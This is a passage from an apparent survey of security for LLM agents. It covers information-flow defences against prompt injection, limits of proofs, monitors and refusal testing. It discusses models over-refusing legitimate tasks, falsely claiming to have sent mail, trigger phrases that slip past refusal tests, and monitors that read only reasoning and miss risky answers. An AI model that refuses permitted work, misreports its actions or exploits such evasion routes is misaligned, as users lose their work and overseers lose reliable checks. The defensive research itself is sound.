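The failures do not contradict the theorem, because once a program endorses data, the theorem protects only secrets, and no secret leaked. Without endorsement, Randori's label check would have stopped the payment. This conclusion follows from the theorem and not from a test, because Garby and colleagues tested the version without endorsement only with the other two models, which had resisted every attack even with endorsement. The failures show that endorsement makes the integrity guarantee depend on the model's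 judgement again, since the model decides what to endorse. It decides before it reads any outside data, but nothing prevents it from endorsing too much.

The next table shows how many of 48 attempts (16 tasks, three times each) succeeded when there was no attack.

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 36 | 36 | 31 |
| Randori without endorsement | – | 30 | 26 |
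| CaMeL, policy checks off | 32 | – | 34 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 18 | – | 18 |

Garby and colleagues conclude that Randori performs as well as CaMeL without its policy checks, and that it provides security with almost no loss in completed tasks. The evidence is weak. With only 16 different tasks, the 95% confidence intervals extend about 20 percentage points or more in each direction. Randori also enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies, which may partly explain why it outperforms CaMeL with policies on. The paper reports no run of Randori with its label checks off, which would be needed to measure how enforcement affects task completion.

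### The price in completed tasks

Zhou and colleagues made that comparison for ELBA, their system for type-checking code written by a model. ELBA tracks information flow with LIO, an existing Haskell library. LIO keeps a current label for the running computation and raises it whenever the computation reads something. Before each write, it checks the current label against the destination. The agent can also run a subtask separately and receive the result as a sealed value, as in the dual-LLM pattern. The subtask can still call any tools its own label permits.

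The policies follow the principle that a model that has read untrusted data keeps only the privileges of the data's source. They also cover some indirect leaks. For example, an agent may open a fixed web address only before it reads sensitive data, because the request itself could reveal something about that data to the site's owner.

In the experiment with forced injections described earlier, the researchers ran each of the 105 combinations of Slack tasks and attacks seven times with each model, or 735 runs per model.

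| Model | Attacks resisted, no policies | Attacks resisted, with policies | Tasks completed, no policies | Tasks completed, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

The policies cost Opus 4.7 about a third of the tasks it would otherwise have completed, and Opus 4.8 about 44%. The attacks are not the reason. When there was no attack at all, Opus 4.7 completed 18 of the 21 Slack tasks without policies and 10 with them. (Most of ELBA's failures without policies were refusals by the model.)

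The loss is so large because many of these tasks ask the agent to act on what it reads. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of tool calls depends on data the agent has to look up. The sequence depends on such data in about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks, but in only 5% of the workspace tasks. If the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a file that outsiders can write to, a strict policy has to block the task.

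More precise labels can allow some tasks that would otherwise be blocked. A mail server can often verify the address of an email's sender, so a system can trust the address even if it can't trust the text. Costa and colleagues nevertheless labelled as untrusted every kind of field that an attack in AgentDojo uses. This gives a clear baseline but probably overstates how many tasks must be blocked.

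FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model to a narrow answer. Suppose the agent should create a calendar event if an email asks for a meeting. The quarantined model may answer only yes or no, so the sender has one bit of influence over the decision. The sender has more influence over the event itself, because the date and participants also come from the email, and the calendar tool has to accept them as untrusted arguments. Costa and colleagues did not evaluate this restriction on the model's answers.

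Another proposal is to identify the messages that influenced a response, regenerate the response from those messages alone, and give it only their labels. This removes the direct influence of the other messages, but the choice of which messages to keep may still depend on them, and a strict proof would have to account for that dependence.

### Asking a person to endorse data

Many agents already ask the user to approve consequential actions. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that an agent that tracks information flow should be compared with one that constantly interrupts its user. Labels can reduce the interruptions, because the runtime needs to ask only about calls that fail the policy check.

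The agent Prudentia extends FIDES in two ways. It gives the planning model the labels and policies so that the model can plan around them. It also lets the model request the user's endorsement of data instead of approval for each call that follows from it. If an email contains a list of ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. The model chooses which kind of request to make, but it cannot skip the request, because the policy check does not depend on the model.

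Kolluri and colleagues measured how many AgentDojo tasks each agent completed without any approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the share was 24.3% for an agent that needs approval for every consequential call, 35.5% for the same agent with labels, 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for Prudentia. With o4-mini, successful tasks required an average of 19.2 approvals per benchmark run with Prudentia and 36.8 with FIDES. Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks there, 73.2% compared with 75.7% for FIDES.

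Prudentia needed no approvals on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, and no attack succeeded. Between 15% and 61% of the attacks diverted the basic agent. But the user's tasks in WASP consist only of posting a comment or voting for a post, so the agent never has to read what other people have written.

No users took part in these experiments. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve every call in a successful harmless run and stop every call that came from an attack. They note that people who see many approval requests tend to approve them without reading, so fewer requests should help. However, each endorsement carries more risk than a single approval. A user who approves a payment sees the amount and the recipient, but a user who endorses an email has to foresee everything the agent might do because of it. If the user misses a planted instruction, the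 agent can carry it out without asking again.

Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the requests to future work, but suggest showing the user the labels and the origin of the data. For the payment file in Randori's two failures, the user would learn that outsiders can write to the file, but would still have to notice that the account number was wrong.

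## Why refusals and other model choices fall outside the proofs

The methods described so far prove that an agent cannot do certain things, such as contact an undeclared host or pass a planted account number to a payment tool. A user also wants the agent to finish the task, and other people may want the model to decline some requests. These proofs guarantee neither behaviour, and better analysers or type systems would not change that.

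### Safety and liveness

In 1977 Leslie Lamport distinguished two kinds of program property. A *safety property* means that something bad never happens, for example that the agent never writes outside notes. The bad thing need not be dangerous. A *liveness property* means that something good eventually happens, for example that the agent eventually saves a summary.

The formal definitions treat a property as a set of infinite traces. (A run that ends counts as repeating its last state forever.)

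- P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite trace has at least one continuation in P. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, gives the definition in this form.

Containment is a safety property, because a run that violates it has a first effect outside D, which no later step can undo. Saving a summary is a liveness property, because an agent that has gone an hour without saving one could still do so in the next step.

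Most requests combine a safety property and a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider (1985) showed in *Defining liveness* that every property is the intersection of one of each. For any property P, let S contain the traces whose finite beginnings can all be continued into P. S is a safety property, since any trace outside S has a beginning that cannot be continued into P. Let L contain P and every trace outside S. Since S contains P, S ∩ L = P. L is a liveness property because every finite trace has a continuation in L. If a finite trace has a continuation in P, that continuation is in L. If it has none, all its continuations lie outside S and are therefore in L.

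If every effect in a run belongs to D, containment also holds when the run is stopped early, even before its first effect. A model that refuses every request produces no effects, so it satisfies containment for any skill and any manifest, even an empty one.

### Two imaginary models

A worst-case proof assumes nothing about the model, so it covers even undesirable models, such as one that answers every prompt with "I can't help with that" or one that always emits the tool call the user asked for.

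A statement about an agent derived purely from facts about its code must be true whether the agent runs on R or on C. If it is false for either, the derivation contains a mistake or a hidden assumption about the model.

Take a mail agent whose declared set D allows it to send messages to anyone in the user's address book. The user makes two requests:

| Request | Agent with model R | Agent with model C |
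|---|---|---|
| Send Ben the minutes of the meeting | sends nothing | sends the minutes |
| Send Ben a threat | sends nothing | sends the threat |

Containment holds in all four cases. "The agent sends the minutes" is false with R, and "the agent does not send the threat" is false with C, so a proof that covers every model cannot establish either claim. A real model will probably send the minutes and decline to send the threat because its developers trained it to, but the proof uses no facts about training.

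The developer can make some statements true for both models by changing the code. If D doesn't include sending mail, the agent can't email a threat, but it can't email the minutes either. If the agent can only choose among twelve fixed messages, no model can use it to write a threat. The runtime could also score each message with a classifier and block any that score above 0.8. The developer could then prove that no message scoring above 0.8 leaves the computer, but not that no threat does, because the classifier can be wrong and nobody has a formal definition of a threat to check it against.

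Proofs can also cover conditional statements, such as "If the model emits a valid call to send the minutes, the runtime sends them," assuming a working mail server. This statement is true with R as well, since R never emits such a call. It is worth proving because a broken gate that blocked every call would also satisfy containment.

### Other choices within the permissions

The same reasoning applies to any two models that differ in a choice the code leaves open. When asked to tidy an inbox, one model may archive the newsletters and another may delete them. If D allows both actions, a containment proof holds equally for both models. The same is true of argument values. If the address book contains two people called Ben, the model may send the minutes to the wrong one.

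A plain-text reply needs no capability, so no theorem about effects rules out the model writing "I have sent the minutes" without having emitted a tool call. The runtime can print its own list of executed calls below the reply. The user then sees "Messages sent: none", which is correct for every model as long as the log is correct.

The model also decides when to stop. Suppose the user asks the mail agent to move a meeting from Thursday to Friday. The agent sends the cancellation, but the model ends its turn before sending the new invitation. Containment holds throughout the run, but everyone now thinks the meeting is off.

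Types restrict these choices without removing them. ELBA, the system that type-checks programs written by a model, can demand a program of type Int, so the model cannot answer with an apology. It can still answer 0. In the bibliography example the required type is BibIO, and the one-line program

```
return ()
```

has that type and does nothing. In the formal semantics of Zhou and colleagues, a call to the model returns Nothing only if the program fails the type check or the nesting limit has run out, so an idle program with the right type counts as a success.

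Their experiments suggest that this happens in practice. With the security policies off, ELBA failed in 263 of 1,344 runs on the Slack tasks of AgentDojo. Zhou and colleagues report that most such failures were refusals by the model, though they give no count. A refusal in English is not a valid Haskell program, and only seven of the 2,688 runs with and without policies ended because the model had used up its attempts to write a program that type-checks, so most of the refusals were presumably well-typed programs that did not do the task. Planted instructions don't seem to have been the main cause of the failures, since the agent failed in 24% of the runs without an attack and 19% of those with one.

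### Is refusal the only gap?

In the abstract of a paper on verification methods, Metere wrongly claims that the paper's three methods cover the whole threat model except for "a single residual", the model's freedom to refuse to act. Metere also wrongly claims that comparing the runtime's log with the observed effects catches this residual at the end of a session.

A run without effects satisfies containment, so a refusal does not violate it, and containment requires no further check on refusals. Containment does not ensure that an agent behaves well, though, and refusal is far from the only gap. According to the body of the same paper, the methods do not eliminate misinformation or uncontrolled use of resources.

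The claim about the log fails on the definition in the companion paper. There Metere lets the check pass if and only if Δ = Λ, where Δ is the multiset (a set that also counts repetitions) of observed changes and Λ that of logged, successfully executed calls. For the summarising skill, this gives:

| What happens | Δ | Λ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent saves the summary | write notes/news.md | write notes/news.md | match |
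| The model refuses | empty | empty | match |
| The model falsely says that it has saved the summary | empty | empty | match |
| The gate blocks the call | empty | empty | match |
| The write fails, but the runtime logs a success | empty | write notes/news.md | mismatch |

A refusal produces neither an effect nor an entry for an executed call, so the two sides still agree. Metere may have been thinking of the case in the bottom row, where the model did act but a fault in the runtime meant that something that should have happened did not.

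Metere's own experiment with hostile messages also contradicts the abstract. When a model refused to write an attack, the runtime let the model's message through because, as he correctly explains, "the gate has nothing to flag" without a real fault.

To detect a refusal, the runtime needs a record of what the user asked for. For the summarising skill, it could check after the run whether notes/news.md is newer than the request. This would detect both the refusal and the false claim of success, but it would miss a refusal written into the file. For the mail agent, a similar check would report the unsent threat as a failure, so someone would still have to judge whether the model was right to refuse.

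### What a monitor can enforce

The runtime sees every tool call, so it can enforce some policies on the agent even if no proof about the model is possible. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that monitors that watch a program and halt it when it is about to break a policy can enforce only safety properties.

The monitor has to decide from what has happened so far. Suppose the policy is that the agent eventually answers every email. If an email is still unanswered after an hour or a day, the agent may yet answer it. The monitor can therefore never conclude that the agent has broken the policy, and halting the agent would only ensure that the email is never answered. The lecture slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* state that a monitor of this kind can enforce a property only if, whenever the property holds for a run, it also holds for every beginning of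 that run.

Monitors can't enforce every safety property. "The agent answers within an hour" is a safety property because the violation is complete once an hour passes without an answer. But a monitor that halts the agent after 59 minutes doesn't prevent the violation, because the hour still runs out. Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's theory to handle such cases by distinguishing the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

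A monitor that can change a program's actions can enforce some properties that are not safety properties. Researchers have proved this using *edit automata*, which model monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert their own. In the case of the meeting that the agent cancelled without sending a new invitation, the runtime could hold back the cancellation until the model had also produced the invitation, and then send both. If the model stopped early, the runtime would send neither, and the meeting would stay on Thursday.

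Holding actions back works only if they can wait and the model doesn't need their results to continue. Inserting an action works only if the code can determine what to insert. A runtime can send "We have received your message" after 59 minutes because the text is always the same, but it can't write a good answer to the email, which is why the developer used a model.

### Limits on loops and time

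Code can guarantee that a run ends. Suppose the runtime allows at most 25 rounds, each with one call to the model and at most one tool call, and cuts off the model after 60 seconds and the tool after 30. The number of remaining rounds falls by one each time and cannot fall below zero, so every run ends within 25 × 90 = 2,250 seconds, or about 38 minutes. This holds for any model if the time limits work and the rest of the code takes negligible time.

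A proof that covers every model can also establish liveness properties, such as "the run eventually ends", as long as the code alone makes them true.

Some agents lack such a limit. In 26 of the 68 unlimited loops that Hou and colleagues confirmed, the model's output controlled when the loop ended. The most common patterns among the 68 were:

| Pattern | Cases |
|---|---|
| Retrying after a failure without a limit | 17 |
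| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 |
| Conversations between several agents without a limit on turns | 14 |

In all but three of the 68 cases, the loop could run up charges for model calls and tie up the model service.

Two of their examples show how such code would behave with model R or one much like it. LiteRAG asks a model for a plan and repeats the request until it can parse the answer. It can't parse "I can't help with that" as a plan, so with model R the program would run forever and pay for every call. An assistant published by NVIDIA loops if the model returns neither text nor a tool call, each time adding the instruction "Respond with a real output" to the conversation. A model that always returned empty text would keep this loop going while the prompt grew. Model R would end it at once, because the code accepts any text as an answer, including a refusal.

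An inner agent limited to 25 turns per run can still take an unlimited number of turns if an outer loop can restart it without limit, whereas limiting the outer loop to ten runs caps the total at 250 turns. Hou and colleagues therefore advise developers to limit the turns in each run, the number and duration of retries, and the size of the message history, and not to rely on the model to stop by itself.

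IAL-Scan is useful for finding missing limits but does not prove that none are missing. When its developers reviewed alerts from two other methods based on language models, they found seven real cases that IAL-Scan had missed, so it found at most 91% of the real cases (68 of 75). Its six false alarms were loops that did have a limit, but in a place or form that the tool failed to recognise.

### Fallbacks and duties in code

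Once the time is up, the runtime can run a *fallback*, a useful action that doesn't need the model. For the summarising skill, the fallback could save the first 200 words of the page in notes/news.md and mark them as an extract. The file would then exist soon after the 38 minutes end, whichever model is used, provided the website and the disk work.

The fallback must not depend on anything the model was supposed to do. Model R never calls fetch.py, so the runtime has to start the script itself. The runtime also needs the address of the page, which the user should enter in a separate field because ordinary code may fail to pick it out of a sentence. The analysis has to check the fallback's own effects against D like any others.

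A fallback can also override a correct refusal. If the mail agent's fallback sent the user's own words whenever the model declined, it would send the threat, so returning the request to the user is safer. Switching to a second model is also risky, because a harmful request then succeeds if either model agrees to it.

Anything that has to happen in every run is best left to code. A company might want its mail agent to tell customers that they are writing to a machine, pass every formal complaint to a member of staff, and delete temporary files. The runtime can add the notice to each message, forward everything that arrives through the complaints form, and delete the files when the run ends. The developer can prove that this code does all three whichever model is used. If the instructions are only in the prompt, the model may not carry them out. Complaints that arrive as ordinary email are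 harder, because someone or something has to recognise them. If the model does this, the developer can no longer prove that every complaint reaches a member of staff.

### Trying again after a refusal

The simplest response to a refusal is to ask again. Suppose that a model refuses 20% of legitimate requests. If each attempt is independent of the others, the probability that at least one of five succeeds is

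1 − 0.2⁵ = 0.99968,

or about 99.97%.

But the same refusal rate can come about in a different way. Suppose that the model always refuses 10% of the requests, perhaps because they contain a word that it associates with danger, and refuses each of the others with probability 1/9. The overall rate for a single attempt is again 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 20%, but the probability of success after n attempts is now

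0.9 × (1 − (1/9)ⁿ),

which can never exceed 90%.

| Attempts | Every request refused with probability 20% | One request in ten always refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.00% | 80.00% |
| 2 | 96.00% | 88.89% |
| 3 | 99.20% | 89.88% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 90.00% |

A test that tries each request once cannot distinguish the two models. With five attempts at each of 10,000 requests, one would leave about three unanswered and the other about 1,000. If the system stores the model's answers and reuses them, as Zhou and colleagues suggest for cases that need determinism, every retry returns the stored refusal and the success rate stays at 80%.

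ELBA asks the model again only after a type error, so it does not retry well-typed refusals. A runtime that retries until it succeeds needs a retry limit. Without one, the run ends with probability 1 if the attempts are independent, but never ends if the model always refuses the request.

Retries also weaken refusals that the user's colleagues would be glad of. Suppose that the model declines to write the threat to Ben 95% of the time. If the runtime makes up to five independent attempts, the probability that the model agrees at least once is

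1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23.

The runtime cannot avoid this by retrying only the mistaken refusals, because it would have to know which requests are harmful.

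## Verifying or measuring the model itself

A language model is also a program. It multiplies and adds numbers in a fixed order, and only the final random draw is unpredictable. Abstract interpretation could in principle analyse these calculations as it does those of any other program, and supply the facts about refusals that are missing from proofs about the surrounding code.

### Intervals through a neuron

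A neural network consists of layers of small units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and usually applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. Take a neuron that computes

y = max(0, 2a − b + 0.5),

where a lies in [0.4, 0.6] and b in [0, 0.2].

| Quantity | Lowest value | Highest value |
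|---|---|---|
| 2a | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| −b | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2a − b + 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| y | 1.1 | 1.7 |

An analyser can do this for every neuron in a layer and use the resulting intervals as inputs to the next layer. If the lowest possible score for "cat" in the last layer of an image classifier is above the highest possible score for every other label, the network labels every picture in the input set as a cat.

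The interval for this neuron is exact, but the error grows with depth because intervals don't record that two neurons depend on the same input. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) give an example in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, lie in [−1, 1]. One layer computes their sum and difference, and the next layer adds these two numbers to get 2x₁, which lies in [−2, 2]. Interval analysis finds that the sum and the difference each lie in [−2, 2] and concludes that the result lies in [−4, 4]. If the second layer also computes the difference of the two numbers and the network has ten such pairs of layers, the final intervals are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times too wide.

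Better verifiers describe each layer's values with formulas in the original inputs, so they would find 2x₁. They still have to approximate each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative. Treating the two cases separately removes the approximation error, but 100 such neurons can have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of cases. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case.

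Abstract interpretation has been used for neural networks since AI2, which Timon Gehr and colleagues presented in 2018. AI2 starts from a summary that covers all slightly altered versions of an image (*Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, 2020).

### The largest transformers so far

Language models are transformers, which are harder to bound than plain ReLU networks because their attention layers multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) proves that finding the exact worst case for a single attention head, one of the many units in such a layer, can be NP-hard with only two tokens (fragments of text). On the heads of GPT-2 small, Ataei's approximate bounds were typically four to twenty times tighter than those of a standard method, but they cover each head separately and not the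 whole model.

The transformers in verification benchmarks are tiny. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on this year's contest for verifiers. Its vision transformer benchmark uses two models with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters (adjustable numbers), which the benchmark's organisers deliberately made shallow and narrow. The verifier must show that the model's label for a small image stays the same when every colour value changes by at most 1/255 of its range. The contest also includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but it has no attention layers, and some of its tasks alter only a single pixel.

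In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) attempted 1,400 verification tasks on ten small models that classify the sentiment of a sentence. They write that transformer verification is still "at a very early stage".

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closest to verifying a real language model. They analysed GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and say they know of no earlier verification of a whole model's output at this size. They tested whether the most likely next token stays the same when the numbers representing the input change slightly. They verified this for 45 of 50 prompts when they compared that token with only the 20 most likely ones, and for 20 of 50 when they included the whole vocabulary of about 50,000.

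These results cover no real text except the original prompt, because the permitted change was only 3% to 7% of the change needed to swap one token for its nearest neighbour. Zhang and colleagues estimated the error for the deeper layers by sampling, with a safety factor of 2. They call the results sound, but a sampled maximum can be lower than the true one. They also proved a bound, but on a small test model it was at least 75 times as large as the estimate. For GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, they verified only which token an early attention layer weights most. They succeeded in 41% of cases, taking about 45 minutes per sample.

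*BlockCert* (2025) includes bounds for selected layers of a newer model, TinyLlama, but assumes a property of the whole network that nobody can currently prove.

### Why a proof of refusal is further away

Image verification requires only that nearby pictures get the same label, so it doesn't need a definition of a cat. The corresponding property for refusals would be that a model that declines a request also declines every rewording of it. But rewordings of a request are not close together. "Send Ben a threat" and "send Ben's threat to the police" share most of their words, though the first makes a threat and the second reports one. A request for "a friendly note mentioning which school his children attend" may be a worse threat than the first, yet it shares almost no words with it.

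A verifier would also need a formal definition of a harmful request. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) concede in *BEAVER* that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so every evaluation has to use a substitute that a computer can check.

The number of possible requests is also enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are

50,257²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

sequences of just 20 tokens. Verifiers handle infinite sets of inputs all the time, but they need a compact summary of the set. An interval wide enough to include two different words also includes countless combinations of numbers that represent no text at all. A network may behave badly on some of those, which would produce false alarms.

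Finally, these methods need the model's weights. A company that keeps its weights private could run the analysis itself, but its customers could not repeat it. The result would also no longer apply once the company updated the model.

### Bounding the probability of a bad output

For large language models, researchers have therefore turned to other guarantees. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) lists guarantees about filters around the model, distributions of prompts and traces of runs, none of which covers the network's worst case. BEAVER, a verifier by Wadhwa and colleagues, bounds the probability that the model's response to a single prompt satisfies a property, which can be any deterministic check on the text.

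BEAVER uses the probabilities that the model assigns to each next token. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. BEAVER grows a tree of partial responses, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and checks each response when it is complete. Suppose that a prompt asks for a colleague's email address and the property is that the response contains no address:

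| Responses checked so far | Passed | Failed | Unresolved | Probability of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 1 | between 0 and 1 |
| "No", with probability 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | between 0.60 and 1 |
| an address, with probability 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | between 0.60 and 0.75 |

The lower bound counts only responses that have passed, and the upper bound adds everything unresolved. Both are correct at every step, so the user can stop at any time. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that extending the most probable partial response first resolves all responses above a given probability in the fewest model calls possible for any method that starts from an empty tree and extends one partial response per call.

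The experiments covered five models with public weights and 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each task had 300 prompts, which combined ordinary benchmark requests with adversarial instructions. A prompt counted as safe if the response passed with a probability of at least 90%, and as risky otherwise. Responses had at most 32 tokens.

| Model | Toxic text: risky / safe / undecided | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided |
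|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

BEAVER left 40% to 54% of the code prompts undecided. The number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length, so an agent that writes long programs or plans would be much harder to analyse.

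Wadhwa and colleagues report that BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts on the toxicity task as a sampling-based verifier. The comparison is somewhat unfair to sampling, because their sampling verifier adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct sampled responses and so loses the main advantage of sampling, that a few samples can give a good estimate. If a model writes toxic text three times out of four, a dozen ordinary samples would show almost beyond doubt that the prompt is risky. BEAVER is more valuable for failures that are too rare to show up in a small sample but probable enough for its search to find.

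The method also works on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the reasoning and then bounded the probability of a bad answer. They tested two such models. Among reasoning texts that ended in a decision to refuse a toxic request, only 5.8% for one model and 3.0% for the other led to an answer that BEAVER certified as risky. On the code task, the rates were 22% and 49% among reasoning texts that contained a secure draft. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed these risky answers.

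*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that searches directly for harmful responses. The method finds a direction in the model's internal state that distinguishes harmful from harmless responses and uses it to steer the search. It then adds up the probabilities that the unsteered model gives to the harmful responses found. This sum is a lower bound on the probability of harm, so it can show that a model is unsafe on a prompt but not that it is safe. If the direction is poor, the search is less effective, but the bound remains valid.

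BEAVER could be applied to tool calls as well as harmful text. Whether a response contains a call to the payment tool is an exact property, so BEAVER could bound its probability if the model's weights are public and the responses are short. However, the bound covers only one prompt, so it no longer applies if an attacker changes a sentence in that prompt.

### Forcing the output into a format

A runtime can also change the model's probabilities. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes *constrained decoding*, in which a program checks before each token which tokens could continue the output without breaking a given format. The program sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, and the runtime samples from the rest. If the checking program is correct, every finished output has the required format, whatever the model's weights are. This is a worst-case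 guarantee, like those for the gate.

Constrained decoding guarantees the form of a tool call, but not that the call is a good idea. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) presents one such method and warns that people could use it to generate valid but malicious tool calls. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) reports that constraints also sometimes make programs less correct, because they can push a model towards code unlike its training data.

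A format can also take away the model's means of refusing. Suppose the mail agent has to output a call to the sending tool, and every such call begins with "{". The user asks it to send Ben a threat. The model gives a probability of 97% to "I", the start of "I can't help with that", and 3% to "{". The runtime sets the probability of "I" to zero, which raises that of "{" to 100%. The model may still refuse, but only in the text of the message, so Ben would get an email that says "I can't help with that".

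The developer can avoid this by including a call named "decline" in the format, but would need to test whether the model uses it as readily as it would refuse in plain English.

*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) considers the reverse constraint, which forces a refusal whenever a classifier labels a request harmful. The paper proves that the system's outputs have the same distribution as those of a simple filter with the same classifier and refusal text. Harmful requests that the classifier misses therefore still reach the model unconstrained.

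### Three thousand tests without a failure

Most evidence about refusals comes from testing. If a model fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the probability of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this is still at least 5% is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 3,000 this gives about 0.001, so a tester who has seen no failures can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided version of the formula, which gives 0.12%. A bound of one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

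The bound applies only to requests drawn from the same distribution as the test. If all the test requests were in English, it doesn't cover requests in Welsh. The trials must also be independent, so 3,000 steps of one long session don't qualify. The bound also assumes that every failure is detected. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a language model's judgments of whether responses were harmful matched a human's in 86% of 400 cases. If a judge misses half of all failures, the bound doubles to 0.2%.

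An adversary who chooses the requests voids the bound entirely. Suppose that a model refuses all harmful requests except those with a certain odd phrase, which occurs in one of every 100,000 requests in the test distribution. The probability that 3,000 trials reveal no failure is

0.99999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97.

The model would almost certainly pass the test. An attacker who discovers the phrase can put it in every request, and the model will fail on all of them. Drawing the test from known attacks helps against those attacks, but not against new ones.

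### How often agents refuse

Within these limits, measurements show what current models usually do, which proofs about code cannot show. Tools seem to make models less likely to refuse harmful requests. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) compares models that accept both images and text, with and without tools, on three sets of such requests. The table gives the percentage of requests that the models failed to refuse.

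| Models | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Models with public weights, average | 40.7 | 47.7 |
| Proprietary models, average | 22.1 | 26.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6 | 18.1 |

The rate rose for every model on every set, by 5.7 percentage points on average. This increase is more informative than the rates themselves, which depend on how hard the benchmark requests are. A refusal rate measured in ordinary chat therefore probably overstates how often the same model would refuse in an agent.

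The result also depends on what counts as a refusal. An agent can write "I'm not comfortable with this" and make the tool call anyway. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) counts such a response as compliance. It identifies unsafe calls by checking the parsed calls, without a language model as judge. This method is better for agents because their effects come from the calls.

A refusal can also be ambiguous because a model may decline a task when it lacks the right tool. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts refusals by whether they mention harm, missing tools, both or neither. A model that declines a harmful task only because it lacks a tool may carry out the task once a developer adds that tool.

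A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests, so tests also need legitimate requests, which should be as similar as possible to the harmful ones. *Before Retrieval Begins* gives the agent the same web address and asks it either to summarise the page or to use it for a harmful purpose, so that only the task differs. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* likewise reports refusals separately for harmful and benign tasks.

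A model can make different decisions on identical requests. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at several temperatures. Decisions flipped between runs at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so the flips there may come from small numerical differences between runs.

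A single response agreed with the verdict from repeated sampling in 92.5% of cases, so a benchmark that samples each request once misjudges about one request in 13. The study recommends at least three samples per request, which should give a better estimate of what the model usually does. Because a harmful request that is refused once may succeed on a retry, testers should also report how often at least one of several attempts succeeds.
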